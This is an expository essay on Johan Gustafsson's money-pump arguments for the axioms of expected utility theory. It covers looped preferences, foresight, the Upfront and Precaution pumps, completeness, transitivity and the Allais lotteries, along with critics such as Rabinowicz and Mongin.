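# Gustafsson's Money-Pump Arguments and the case for coherent preferences

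## From the first money pump to one that works against foresight, 1955 to 2020

A money pump is a series of offers, all known to the agent in advance, in which the agent's preferences lead them to pay for something they could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. They reason that if a pattern would lead an otherwise sensible agent to make such a payment, the fault must lie in the pattern. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan E. Gustafsson (2022) applies this method to all of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational preference under uncertainty. He argues that anyone whose preferences break one of the theory's axioms is open to a money pump or, for one axiom, to something very close to one.

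### Prospects, preferences and the four axioms

Expected utility theory is about preferences over prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of the world that leaves out nothing the agent cares about. A sure prospect has only one possible outcome. The basic relation in the theory is "at least as preferred as". An agent for whom X is at least as preferred as Y, but not the reverse, prefers X to Y. If the relation holds in both directions the agent is indifferent, and if it holds in neither the agent has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. The theory then requires that there be some function u, which gives each outcome o a number, such that X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when

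Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o)

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X and the sums run over all outcomes. Suppose a holiday has utility 10 for someone, a concert ticket 4, and an evening at home 0. A coin flip between the holiday and the evening at home then has an expected utility of 5, and this person must prefer the flip to the ticket. The theory leaves the numbers themselves open. It constrains how preferences fit together and is silent on what anyone should want.

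For prospects with a finite number of possible outcomes, four axioms jointly entail the theory:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, they also prefer a lottery between X and some third prospect Z to the same lottery with Y in the place of X.
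- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then they prefer some lottery between X and Z to Y, and Y to some other lottery between X and Z.

The oldest and most discussed money pump is aimed at a loop of strict preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### The department head and the three posts

The example goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), which credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. A department head offers Mr. S. three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate, and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank outweighs the $500 difference in salary. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is enough to outweigh rank. The department head lets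 him move from assistant to associate for $25, then from associate to full for another $25. He then calls Mr. S. back, because Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one.

Davidson and colleagues mainly objected that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally at all, since he prefers another job to whichever one he takes. The bribes were an embellishment, but Gustafsson's retelling centers on the payments. A dean gives the candidate contract A, the full professorship, and the candidate then pays $20 to swap it for C (assistant), $20 to swap C for B (associate) and $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now holds contract A again and is $60 poorer. The term "money pump" dates from 1965.

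Such preferences can arise in ordinary ways. One of Gustafsson's examples is a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. That person prefers one lump to two and two to three, but prefers three to one because the difference is noticeable and they like sweet coffee. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), discusses a lawn that people cross to save time. Each extra crossing saves time and does no visible damage, so one more always seems worthwhile, yet a lawn that nobody crosses is better than a ruined one.

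The standard version of the pump needs only one payment. Let A⁻ be A with a dollar less for the agent. Gustafsson calls A⁻ a souring of A, because it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. He assumes that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers some small enough souring of A to B. Without this assumption, the agent could escape every pump by never preferring to pay for anything. The agent starts with A. An exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, and the agent accepts both trades. The exploiter then offers A⁻ for B. The agent prefers A⁻ to B, so they accept again and end up with the item they started with and a dollar less.

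### How foresight stops the pump

This agent treats every trade as if it were the last. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that nobody has to do this, since a person who sees where the trades are heading can turn one down. A defender of the pump can't answer him by hiding the later offers from the agent, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do is not a sign of irrationality. A convincing pump therefore has to work on an agent who knows the entire sequence of offers from the start.

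The usual way to make foresight precise is backward induction, in which the agent predicts their last choice, uses that prediction to work out the choice before it, and so on back to the present. At the third offer, the agent would trade B for A⁻. At the second, they would refuse B and keep C, because accepting would lead to A⁻, and they prefer C to A and so presumably to A minus a dollar. At the first, they accept C because they prefer it to A and expect to keep it. They end up with C without having paid anything.

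By the 1990s this had become the common view, and Rabinowicz had defended it himself in 1995. Two years later he found a pump that foresight does not stop. The standard pump ends as soon as the agent refuses a trade. Rabinowicz's pump has three rounds, and the exploiter repeats any refused offer in the next round. His version charges for every trade, but a single payment at the end is enough. In this pump, the agent's final holding depends only on how many trades they make. They end with A after no trades, C after one, B after two and A⁻ after three.

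In the last round the agent always trades, because the exploiter offers something they prefer and no offers follow. In the second round, if the agent accepted the first offer, they hold C. Trading again leads to A⁻, and refusing leads to B after the last trade. They prefer A⁻, so they trade. If they refused the first offer, they still hold A. Trading then leads to B and refusing to C, and they prefer B, so they trade in this case too. In the first round, therefore, accepting leads to A⁻ and refusing to B. The agent accepts, trades three times and pays the dollar, knowing what is happening. Rabinowicz proved that the result holds for loops of any length and any number of full circuits, provided the small payments never reverse the agent's preferences.

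The argument's weak point is what the agent must believe about themselves. Backward induction assigns a choice to every point in the tree, including points the agent could reach only by having already chosen irrationally. It is unclear why an agent who has just chosen irrationally should trust themselves to choose rationally from then on. Gustafsson shows how this doubt can defeat the argument. Suppose the agent predicts that they would end up with C if they accepted the first trade, because they would irrationally pass up B, and that they would end up with B if they refused it. They should then refuse, since they prefer B to C. Accepting would be irrational, so the mistake they predict would occur only after an irrational choice. The predictions are consistent, and the agent pays nothing. To rule them out, one has to insist that a rational agent would keep trusting their own rationality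 even after evidence against it, which is hard to defend.

Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, offered a partial solution, a decision problem that does not need the disputed assumption. The agent in it does poorly, ending up with A when a different series of choices would have brought them A plus some money. But nobody has taken anything from them, and Rabinowicz thought at the time that real exploitation would always need the assumption.

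### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) showed in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that he was wrong about that. They reversed the order of the offers, so that the request for money comes first, and made the series end when the agent accepts an offer, whereas the standard pump ends when the agent refuses one. The agent again starts with A.

| Choice node | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
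|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻, and no further offers | on to node 2 |
| 2 | B, and no further offers | on to node 3 |
| 3 | C | A |

The agent accepts the first offer, though it looks absurd to give away a dollar for nothing, because they foresee how they would respond to the later offers. At node 3 they would take C, which they prefer to A. At node 2 they would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and they would take B. At node 1 they are therefore choosing between A⁻ now and B later, and they prefer A⁻, so they pay at once. Refusing all three offers would have left them with A and the dollar, but they can foresee that they would not refuse all three.

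At every node in this tree, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such problems BI-terminating. A much weaker assumption about self-trust is enough for these problems, namely that the agent remains rational at nodes they can reach without choosing irrationally, and trusts themselves to be rational at other such nodes. The argument assumes nothing about what happens after an irrational choice.

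The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that refusing at node 1 is rational. Then the agent would reach node 2 having made only rational choices, and would choose rationally there. Suppose also that refusing at node 2 is rational. Then the agent would reach node 3 by rational choices too, and at node 2 can expect to take C there. But then refusing at node 2 means getting C instead of B, which is irrational for someone who prefers B. So the second supposition is false, and the agent would take B at node 2. Refusing at node 1 therefore means getting B instead of A⁻, which is irrational for someone who prefers A⁻. So the first supposition is also false, and the agent has to pay.

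No proof of this kind is available for the persistent exploiter. We can show that refusing the first trade, if rational, leads to B. But to show that refusing is irrational, we would also have to show that accepting leads to A⁻, and accepting might itself be irrational, in which case the agent could choose anything afterwards. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem because no further choices follow if the agent accepts.

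The construction extends to longer loops, with the exploiter asking for the payment first and then offering the other items one after another. If the agent's preferences survive a one-cent difference at every step, a long enough series of offers makes them pay more than a million dollars at the first node. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, remarks that the case against the foresight response "has not quite caught on yet" and cites works from 2020 and 2022 as examples.

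Gustafsson accepts the objection that the agent does nothing wrong at node 1, since given what they would do later, they cannot keep A for free and A⁻ is the best they can get. He is criticizing the agent's set of preferences, which puts A out of reach. A second objection is that the agent may care about being fleeced, and so may prefer B to A⁻-when-I-could-have-kept-A even though they prefer A⁻ to B. Gustafsson replies that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, and that it does require indifference to this bit of history. Some such rule is unavoidable, since without one any sequence of choices could be excused by redescribing the outcomes finely enough, but his argument relies heavily on it and a critic could well dispute how he applies it.

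### What the later pumps take for granted

The book's other money pumps have different trees but share three assumptions with this one. The first is decision-tree separability, the assumption that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. This justifies the step at node 3, where the agent takes C over A without regard to the offers they have passed up. An agent who planned to refuse every offer, and stuck to the plan against their preference at node 3, would keep A without paying. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson devotes a chapter to rejecting it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that separability amounts to giving the agent no memory. This slightly overstates the assumption, since the agent may remember every offer, but separability does make those memories irrelevant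 to what it is rational to do next, which is itself contentious.

The second assumption is the principle of unexploitability. Suppose an agent knows what decision problem they face and has two plans available, one that amounts to turning down all of an exploiter's offers and one that leads to a soured version of the same prospect. If they prefer the unsoured version, it is irrational to follow the plan that leads to the soured one. The wording is deliberately narrow. John Cantwell had devised a pump in which an agent with looped preferences always ends up with A⁻, B⁻ or C⁻ when the unsoured version was available. But an agent who starts with A and finishes with C⁻ may prefer C⁻ to A, in which case it is hard to say that they have been exploited.

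Unexploitability is the premise that allows the inference from "this agent pays" to "this agent is irrational". Rabinowicz, who built the first pump to survive foresight, doubted that inference. He argued that preferences can have good grounds even when acting on them has bad results. He compared a married couple with shared property. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, the husband prefers z to y, and a trader who deals with each in turn can lead them from x to y to z and back to x, at a price, though neither spouse is irrational. An agent who cannot control their own later choices may be in much the same position. Brian Hedden drew a similar comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Gustafsson's reply to it applies here too. The couple lose money because they want different things, whereas the agent has exactly the same preferences at node 1 and node 3. That answers the analogy fairly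 well, but it does not address the possibility that a preference is both well grounded and costly. In their 2020 paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz establish that agents with looped preferences will pay, but they expressly leave open whether such exploitability proves irrationality. Gustafsson's book adds the premise that it does.

The third assumption is the principle of preferential invulnerability. If a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then rationality forbids that combination in all situations. The idea is that rationality is not a matter of luck, so whether someone is rational should not depend on whether they happen to meet an exploiter. This answers the objection that hardly anyone meets a money pump. It also limits the conclusion, because the argument gives no reason to think that people with looped preferences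 lose much money in practice.

The situation does have to be possible, though, and in a case from John Broome it seems not to be. Someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home when the mountains are the only alternative, since staying would then be cowardly. These preferences don't form a loop, because "home when the alternative is Rome" and "home when the alternative is mountaineering" are different outcomes. Adding a preference for mountaineering over home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome closes a loop, but no one could offer a choice between those two outcomes, so no one could run the pump. Gustafsson replies with his rule about outcomes. He argues that this person may rationally care about the cowardice but not about which alternative was available. The outcome is then "staying at home without being a coward", which an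 exploiter can offer against mountaineering, so the Upfront Money Pump is possible again.

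## The 2022 argument that rational preferences are complete

The pump for looped preferences works only on an agent who has a preference at every step, whereas the axiom of completeness concerns people who lack one. Gustafsson's example is a choice between an apple (A) and an orange (B). They differ so much that someone may be unable to compare them, and so have a preferential gap, which is neither a preference nor indifference. Jean-Paul Sartre's graver example is someone who must either care for their mother or fight for their country. Robert Aumann described a milder case in 1962, in which someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, but prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability at which the preference flips, and this person may have a gap over a range of probabilities.

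### Telling a gap from indifference

Gaps and indifference can lead to the same choices, since in both cases the person might take either fruit. If we replaced every indifference with a gap in a set of preferences that fit expected utility theory, the new preferences would be no easier to exploit than the old ones. Completeness would then have no practical content, so Gustafsson needs a difference that shows up in choices, and he uses sourings to get one. Someone who is indifferent between the fruits will take the orange once the apple costs a dollar, but someone with a gap may still prefer neither. Gustafsson therefore stipulates that a gap remains after at least some souring of at least one of the options. Some gaps might disappear under any souring, but for his purposes these can count as indifference.

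Philosophers often run this test in the other direction, improving one option slightly to see whether the person now prefers it. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that the small-improvement argument is one of three variants with the same conclusion, and they derive the conditions of rationality under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They also find that the test need not reveal any problem for choosing rationally, so Gustafsson still has to show what is wrong with having a gap in one's preferences.

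His argument needs gaps that remain after some souring of either option. He makes the substantive assumption that if a gap remains after some souring of one option, it also remains after some souring of the other. His reason is that a person with a gap is perplexed about how the options compare, and the perplexity should be symmetrical. But some prospects may have no sourings. A person might have a gap between existing and never having existed, and it is hard to see what a slightly worse version of never having existed would be. Gustafsson replies that the theory can be restricted to prospects whose outcomes could result from some decision the agent might face.

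### A pump that does not force the loss

The simplest pump against a gap has two choices. Someone holding the apple can keep it or go on to a second choice, between the apple minus a dollar (A⁻) and the orange. Suppose they also have a gap between A⁻ and the orange. Then taking A⁻ at the second choice is not irrational, because they don't prefer the orange to it. Going on doesn't look irrational either, because it may lead to the orange, and they don't prefer the apple to the orange. But if they go on and then take A⁻, they have paid a dollar for an apple they already had.

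This pump is a poor way to make money. The agent may well take the orange, and then the exploiter has only swapped an orange for an apple, which need not benefit the exploiter or harm the agent. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. This one is non-forcing because rationality permits the steps that lead to the loss without requiring all of them. A variant from Peter Hammond is also non-forcing. In it, the agent first decides whether to face a choice between A⁻ and B or one between A and B⁻, which is the orange minus a dollar. Whichever they pick, they may end up a dollar worse off than they had to be, but they may also end up with a fruit and no dollar lost.

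### The precaution rule

Gustafsson still uses the two-step pump to ask where its victim went wrong. He first claims that going on and then taking A⁻ is an irrational sequence of choices, since it leaves the agent with a soured version of something they could have had. He then assumes that if an agent's preferences and beliefs are in order, an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice. Nobody chooses a whole sequence at once, so a requirement that applied only to the sequence could never keep anyone from completing it.

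Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample to this assumption in 2012. Suppose that an agent with a gap is undecided between two complete rankings. The first puts B above A and A above A⁻, and the second puts A above A⁻ and A⁻ above B. Going on is permissible by the first ranking and taking A⁻ is permissible by the second, but the sequence is impermissible by both. Gustafsson objects that this agent chooses without considering what comes next. Rabinowicz suggested a repair in which the agent is wrongly confident that they will take B. Gustafsson answers that the irrationality of the sequence still doesn't guide the agent at any moment. That answer will persuade only those who already think that every requirement of rationality must bear on some particular choice, and a defender of plans has no reason to accept that.

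If one of the two choices is irrational, Gustafsson argues, it must be the first. By the second choice the unsoured apple is no longer available, and by decision-tree separability only the options still available matter. The agent has no preference between A⁻ and B, so taking A⁻ cannot be irrational. One could object that an agent who assumes that going on was rational must take the orange, because taking A⁻ would make going on a mistake. Gustafsson rejects this reasoning as a form of the sunk-cost fallacy. He argues that regret also supports blaming the first choice, since the agent then turned down something they prefer to what they ended up with.

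So far, the argument shows that going on is irrational only for an agent who then takes A⁻. The last step extends this conclusion to an agent who takes the orange, B. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational never depends on what the agent will in fact do later, although it may depend on what they expect to do. An agent who took B had the same preferences and beliefs when they went on as they would have had if they had then taken A⁻. So if going on is irrational in one case, it is irrational in both. In 2016, Gustafsson argued that taking A⁻ makes the earlier choice irrational and that taking B would have left it permissible. He now rejects that view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on what the agent later does.

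The result is a precaution rule. Suppose an agent can take X now or go on to a choice between X⁻ and Y. If they prefer X to X⁻, do not prefer Y to X⁻, and know all this, they must take X. Gustafsson also gives a quicker argument, which he considers slightly less conclusive, for a broader version of the rule. Going on cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to X, but it can lead to X⁻ without any further irrationality.

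### The Precaution Money Pump

An agent who follows the rule keeps the apple and avoids the two-step pump. But an exploiter can use the rule to pump them through a longer series of choices. The agent again starts with A. Let A⁼ be the apple minus two dollars. Suppose that the agent has a gap between the orange and each of A, A⁻ and A⁼, and also between the apple and B⁻.

| Choice node | One option | The other option |
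|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻, and no further choices | on to node 2 |
| 2 | A⁼, and no further choices | on to node 3 |
| 3 | B, and no further choices | on to node 4 |
| 4 | A | B⁻ |

We work backwards from node 4, where the agent has a gap between A and B⁻ and might take either. At node 3, they can take the orange (B) now or go on to a choice that might leave them with the orange minus a dollar (B⁻). They do not prefer A to B⁻, so the precaution rule applies and they must take B. Node 2 is therefore, in effect, a choice between A⁼ and B, and they have a gap here too and might take either. At node 1, they can take A⁻ now or go on to that choice. A⁼ is a souring of A⁻, and they do not prefer B to A⁼, so the precaution rule applies again and they must take A⁻. On Gustafsson's account, rationality has therefore required them to pay a dollar for an apple they could have kept for free.

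This tree is not BI-terminating, since the agent may rationally go on at node 2 and then faces another choice. Gustafsson can still avoid assuming that agents trust their own rationality after an irrational choice. Suppose first that the agent could reach node 4 without choosing irrationally. Then, by the reasoning above, going on at node 3 would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose next that they could get only as far as node 3. They would take B there, so node 2 would be an open choice between A⁼ and B, and the rule would make it irrational to go on at node 1, which is another contradiction. Suppose finally that they could get only as far as node 2. They would have to take A⁼ there, so going on at node 1 would get them A⁼ instead of A⁻, which they prefer. Going on at node 1 is therefore irrational. If the gap is robust to small differences in money, the exploiter can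 add rounds at the start until the first offer is to pay a large sum to be left alone.

The agent in the Upfront Money Pump pays because they foresee that they would give up A, whereas this agent pays a dollar because they might otherwise pay two, and only they could make that happen. This agent could instead go on twice and take the orange, or go on three times and keep the apple, without going against any of their preferences. Many readers will think that a sensible person would just do one of these.

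### An agent who knows how they will break ties

To make that reaction more precise, suppose that the agent in the two-step pump follows a tie-breaking rule when they prefer neither option, and is certain that under this rule they would choose the orange over A⁻. This agent seems to need no precaution, since they know that going on will lead to the orange. Teddy Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz both discussed such rules in 2000.

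Gustafsson replies that his derivation of the precaution rule assumed nothing about what the agent expects to choose, so its premises are no less plausible when the agent is certain. He suspects that the objection seems persuasive because of a different idea, that an agent who is certain of following a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to depart from it. If this idea were true, the derivation would fail, because taking A⁻ at the second choice would be irrational. But the idea conflicts with separability, and he leaves it for his chapter on resolute choice.

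The reply is correct about the logic, but it makes the rule look stranger. Gustafsson agrees that the rationality of a choice can depend on the agent's beliefs about their later choices, and backward induction relies on such beliefs. Yet under the precaution rule, an agent who is certain of taking the orange has to act like one who has no idea what they will choose. Suppose an agent was sure of taking the orange but unexpectedly took the soured apple. It is not obvious that going on was a mistake. One could instead say that they predicted badly, or that nothing they did was irrational at the time.

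### Which assumptions carry the argument

Like the argument against loops, this one relies on separability, unexploitability, preferential invulnerability, backward induction at points the agent can reach without irrationality, and the possibility of the situation. It adds the following:

- A gap survives some souring of at least one option (a stipulation).
- If a gap survives some souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other.
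- Passing up X and then taking X⁻ is an irrational sequence.
- An agent whose preferences and beliefs are in order cannot make an irrational sequence of choices without making an irrational choice.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact chooses later.

The last three are needed only to derive the precaution rule, so anyone who finds the rule obvious can drop them. The symmetry assumption matters more than its brief defense suggests. If the agent's preferential gap persisted when the apple was soured but not when the orange was, they would prefer A to B⁻ and would take A at node 4. Going on at node 1 could then lead to the unsoured apple, and the rule would no longer require them to pay.

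Separability is the assumption most open to challenge, because the argument uses it twice, to show that choosing A⁻ is permissible in the two-step pump and to reject the tie-breaker. It is also easier to give up here than in the case of loops. To avoid paying, an agent with looped preferences has to act against a strict preference at some point, but an agent with a gap can, for example, never take something worse than an option they have turned down. In the two-step pump, this only means taking the orange over a soured apple that they don't prefer to it.

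### What completeness asks of an agent

A more familiar objection to completeness is that nobody has an opinion on every possible pair of options, and nobody could store that many. Gustafsson accepts this but denies that completeness requires it. On his view, to prefer X to Y is to be disposed to rank X above Y in one's mind if one compared them. He compares this to a calculator, which does not store the sum of every pair of numbers but uses a procedure to produce any sum on request. He notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its modern form, had a similar idea of completeness in 1944. They required only that people be able to say which of two alternatives they prefer when shown both.

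This deals with the worry about storage, but it does not help someone who compares the apple and the orange carefully and still has no ranking. On the dispositional view, that person does violate completeness, and only the money pump gives them a reason to change.

### Later arguments for completeness

Gustafsson has since published *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness* in *Theory and Decision* (May 2025). A different line of argument doesn't involve sequences of choices, so it doesn't depend on separability or any precaution rule. It starts from Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) combine this with a principle they call Personal Good. This is roughly the principle that one lottery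 is better overall than another if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, without changing anyone's probability of existing.

Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, so that neither is better for a person and they are not equally good. A slightly improved artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. A fair coin toss determines which lives two people will lead.

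| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | first person artist, second person banker | first person banker, second person artist |
| Lottery 2 | both artists, with slightly improved lives | both bankers |

Each outcome of Lottery 2 seems incomparable with each outcome of Lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better. But both lotteries give each person an even chance of the artist's life or the banker's, and the artist's life is better in Lottery 2. By Personal Good, Lottery 2 is therefore better. If both principles are true, the artist's life and the banker's must be comparable.

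The proof also assumes that the lotteries are available for comparison, that two outcomes are incomparable if they differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person has, and that incomparability survives some small improvement or worsening. Tarsney and colleagues argue that these assumptions are modest, and extend the argument from single lives to whole populations.

Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for a defender of incomparability is to give up Negative Dominance. On one view, calling two lives incomparable means that it is indeterminate which is better. If the artist's life is at least as good, the heads outcome of Lottery 2 is better than both outcomes of Lottery 1, and if the banker's life is better, the tails outcome is. So it is definite that some outcome of Lottery 2 is better than both, though indeterminate which, and that may be all that a sensible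 version of Negative Dominance should require. Negative Dominance also conflicts with Personal Good when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, even if no lives are incomparable. Tarsney and colleagues construct a lottery in which each possible person, if they exist, has a two-thirds chance of a good life although total welfare is certain to be negative, and another in which the chance is one third although the total is certain to be positive. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, but on a total utilitarian view Negative Dominance implies that it is not. At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions, which weakens the case for relying on both in the finite example.

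This argument is about which lives and outcomes are better, whereas Gustafsson's is about what a rational agent prefers. Someone could accept his conclusion and still hold that neither of two lives is better, so long as they prefer one or are indifferent. The closest counterpart for preferences is a result in Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). If an agent's preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich set of options, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, which, like completeness, is an axiom of expected utility theory. One could take this as an argument for completeness, but Lederman also develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence. Gustafsson also couldn't combine the result with his own defense of Independence to support completeness, because his money pump for Independence already assumes that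 preferences are complete.

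## From completeness to expected utility in the 2022 book

Someone can compare every pair of options, have no loop of strict preferences, and still violate transitivity. Gustafsson's example is again the coffee drinker, who now cares only about taste. They are therefore indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. Transitivity would require them to like one lump at least as much as three, since they like one at least as much as two, and two at least as much as three. But only one of the three comparisons is a strict preference, so the Upfront Money Pump has no loop of strict preferences to exploit.

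Here A is three lumps, B is one lump and C is two lumps. That pump works only if the agent would give up A for C at the last node. The coffee drinker is indifferent between A and C, so they might keep A. They also refuse B, because C is at least as good as B and A is better. They then have no reason to pay at the start. The pump also fails against someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A. Completeness and the ban on loops rule out every violation of transitivity except these two patterns, and the book gives two separate arguments against them.

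### Breaking ties with small payments

One argument turns indifference into strict preference by assuming that someone who is indifferent between X and Y must prefer X to any souring of Y. The coffee drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. Suppose they would rather have three lumps and pay two cents than have one lump for free. By the assumption, they must prefer one lump to two lumps less a cent, and two lumps to three lumps less two cents. Suppose that they still have the second preference if the two lumps cost a cent. Their preferences then form a loop: they prefer one lump to two lumps less a cent, two lumps less a cent to three lumps less two cents, and three lumps less two cents to one lump. The Upfront Money Pump works on this loop.

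But the assumption is a special case of transitivity, and people who doubt transitivity often doubt it in just this kind of case. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston, whether the Boston trip is free or costs $1, yet prefer the free Boston trip to the $1 one. Gustafsson concedes that he cannot use the assumption against this person without begging the question. He answers that their indifference behaves exactly like a preferential gap, because it persists when one option is soured, and that a variant of the Precaution Money Pump will therefore exploit them. This is a fair answer if one accepts the precaution rule, but someone who rejects the rule can remain indifferent between the free trip to Austin and the $1 trip to Boston.

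Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A can be exploited on the weaker assumption that slightly improving one of two equally preferred options does not make it worse than the other. The exploiter adds a slightly improved C to the series just before the final choice between C and A. By the precaution rule, the agent would take the improved C, so they would take B before that, and so they pay at the start. This argument doesn't work on the coffee drinker, who is indifferent between B and C and so might prefer the improved C to B.

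### Three gambles that form a loop

The other argument builds gambles from the unchanged options. The gambles depend on three events, each with positive probability, exactly one of which will occur.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

Gustafsson assumes a dominance principle, on which an agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first gamble's outcome is at least as preferred in every event and strictly preferred in some event with positive probability. The coffee drinker must then prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because Gamble 1 gives them A instead of B in Event 1 and they are indifferent between the two gambles' outcomes in the other events. For the same reason, they must prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 3 (A instead of B in Event 3) and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1 (A instead of B in Event 2). The exploiter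 can then run the Upfront Money Pump with the gambles in place of the cups of coffee.

Dominance does not assume transitivity, and the person choosing between Austin and Boston does not object to it. But it comes close to assuming independence, which the book later defends using transitivity. Suppose two gambles both give Z if a coin lands tails, but on heads the first gives X and the second gives Y. If an agent prefers X to Y, dominance requires them to prefer the first gamble, and so does independence. Gustafsson acknowledges the overlap and says that the souring argument is better in this respect. He adds that he can rebut the usual counterexamples to dominance without relying on transitivity. But rebutting counterexamples does not provide a positive argument for dominance, and a reader who wants each axiom to have its own money pump should prefer the souring argument, even though it depends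 on the precaution rule.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objected that the construction, as it first appeared in a 2010 paper by Gustafsson, does not cover every agent with intransitive preferences. The probabilities of the events depend on the agent's beliefs, and an agent who assigns one event zero probability loses one of the three strict preferences, which breaks the loop. Mongin considered it a more serious problem that preferences may depend on the events themselves. In his example, a rock climber is choosing between three peaks, at 4,810, 4,633 and 4,061 meters, and is uncertain how fit he will be next year. If his fitness is excellent, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if it is mediocre, all will be equally horrendous. He will prefer the highest peak to the lowest only if his fitness is fair, and even then he will be indifferent between neighboring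 peaks. If the events are the three levels of fitness, the climber has a strict preference in only one of them, so no loop results.

A roulette wheel could pick the event instead. Mongin replies that the climber would still be uncertain about their fitness, so there would be nine states of the world, and no color on the wheel would correspond to a single ranking of the peaks.

The book does not discuss this note, but it offers ways to answer much of it. By the principle of preferential invulnerability, a pump has to work in only one possible situation, so it is enough that the agent could give all three events some probability. As for the roulette wheel, suppose the climber already ranks the peaks intransitively, given their uncertainty about their fitness. The spin gives them no evidence about their fitness, so they should rank the peaks the same way whatever color comes up. However, this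 answer applies dominance to uncertain prospects as well as final outcomes, and that form of dominance overlaps with independence.

### The Allais lotteries

The best-known objection to independence comes from Maurice Allais, who described four lotteries in 1953. In dollars, they are as follows.

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
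| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer Lottery 1 to Lottery 2 because Lottery 1 makes them a millionaire for certain. They also prefer Lottery 4 to Lottery 3, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But Lotteries 1 and 2 differ in exactly the way that Lotteries 3 and 4 do, because only the last column changes between the pairs, and both lotteries in each pair have the same entry in that column.

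In Gustafsson's pump against these preferences, the agent starts with a ticket that gives them Lottery 3 if a fair coin lands heads and Lottery 2 if it lands tails. The exploiter offers to go away for $1. If the agent refuses, the exploiter tosses the coin and offers, for $2, to replace Lottery 3 with Lottery 4 or Lottery 2 with Lottery 1. The agent would accept either exchange, assuming that $2 is too little to reverse their preferences.

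The agent can foresee this and work out the resulting chances. The original ticket gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and so does a coin toss between Lottery 4 and Lottery 1. Refusing at the start would therefore leave the agent with the same chances but $2 poorer, so they pay $1 to avoid that. They could have kept the ticket for free by turning down every offer.

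The pump's only assumption about attitudes to risk is that a gamble is worse if it has the same probabilities but a slightly worse outcome in each case. Lara Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle. The series also ends when the agent pays, so the argument needs only the weak assumption about self-trust that the Upfront Money Pump needs. Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* (2020) gives an earlier argument against the same preferences, but it is not strictly a money pump because the agent does not end up with a soured version of what they could have kept.

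The book uses the same pump against the preferences Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. To win $100, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Here too the preference reverses when both bets also pay on yellow.

### From weak to strong independence

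Allais preferences violate the independence axiom needed for expected utility theory only if the agent also has a preference between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The money pump against these preferences therefore removes an objection to the axiom, but Gustafsson still has to argue for the axiom itself.

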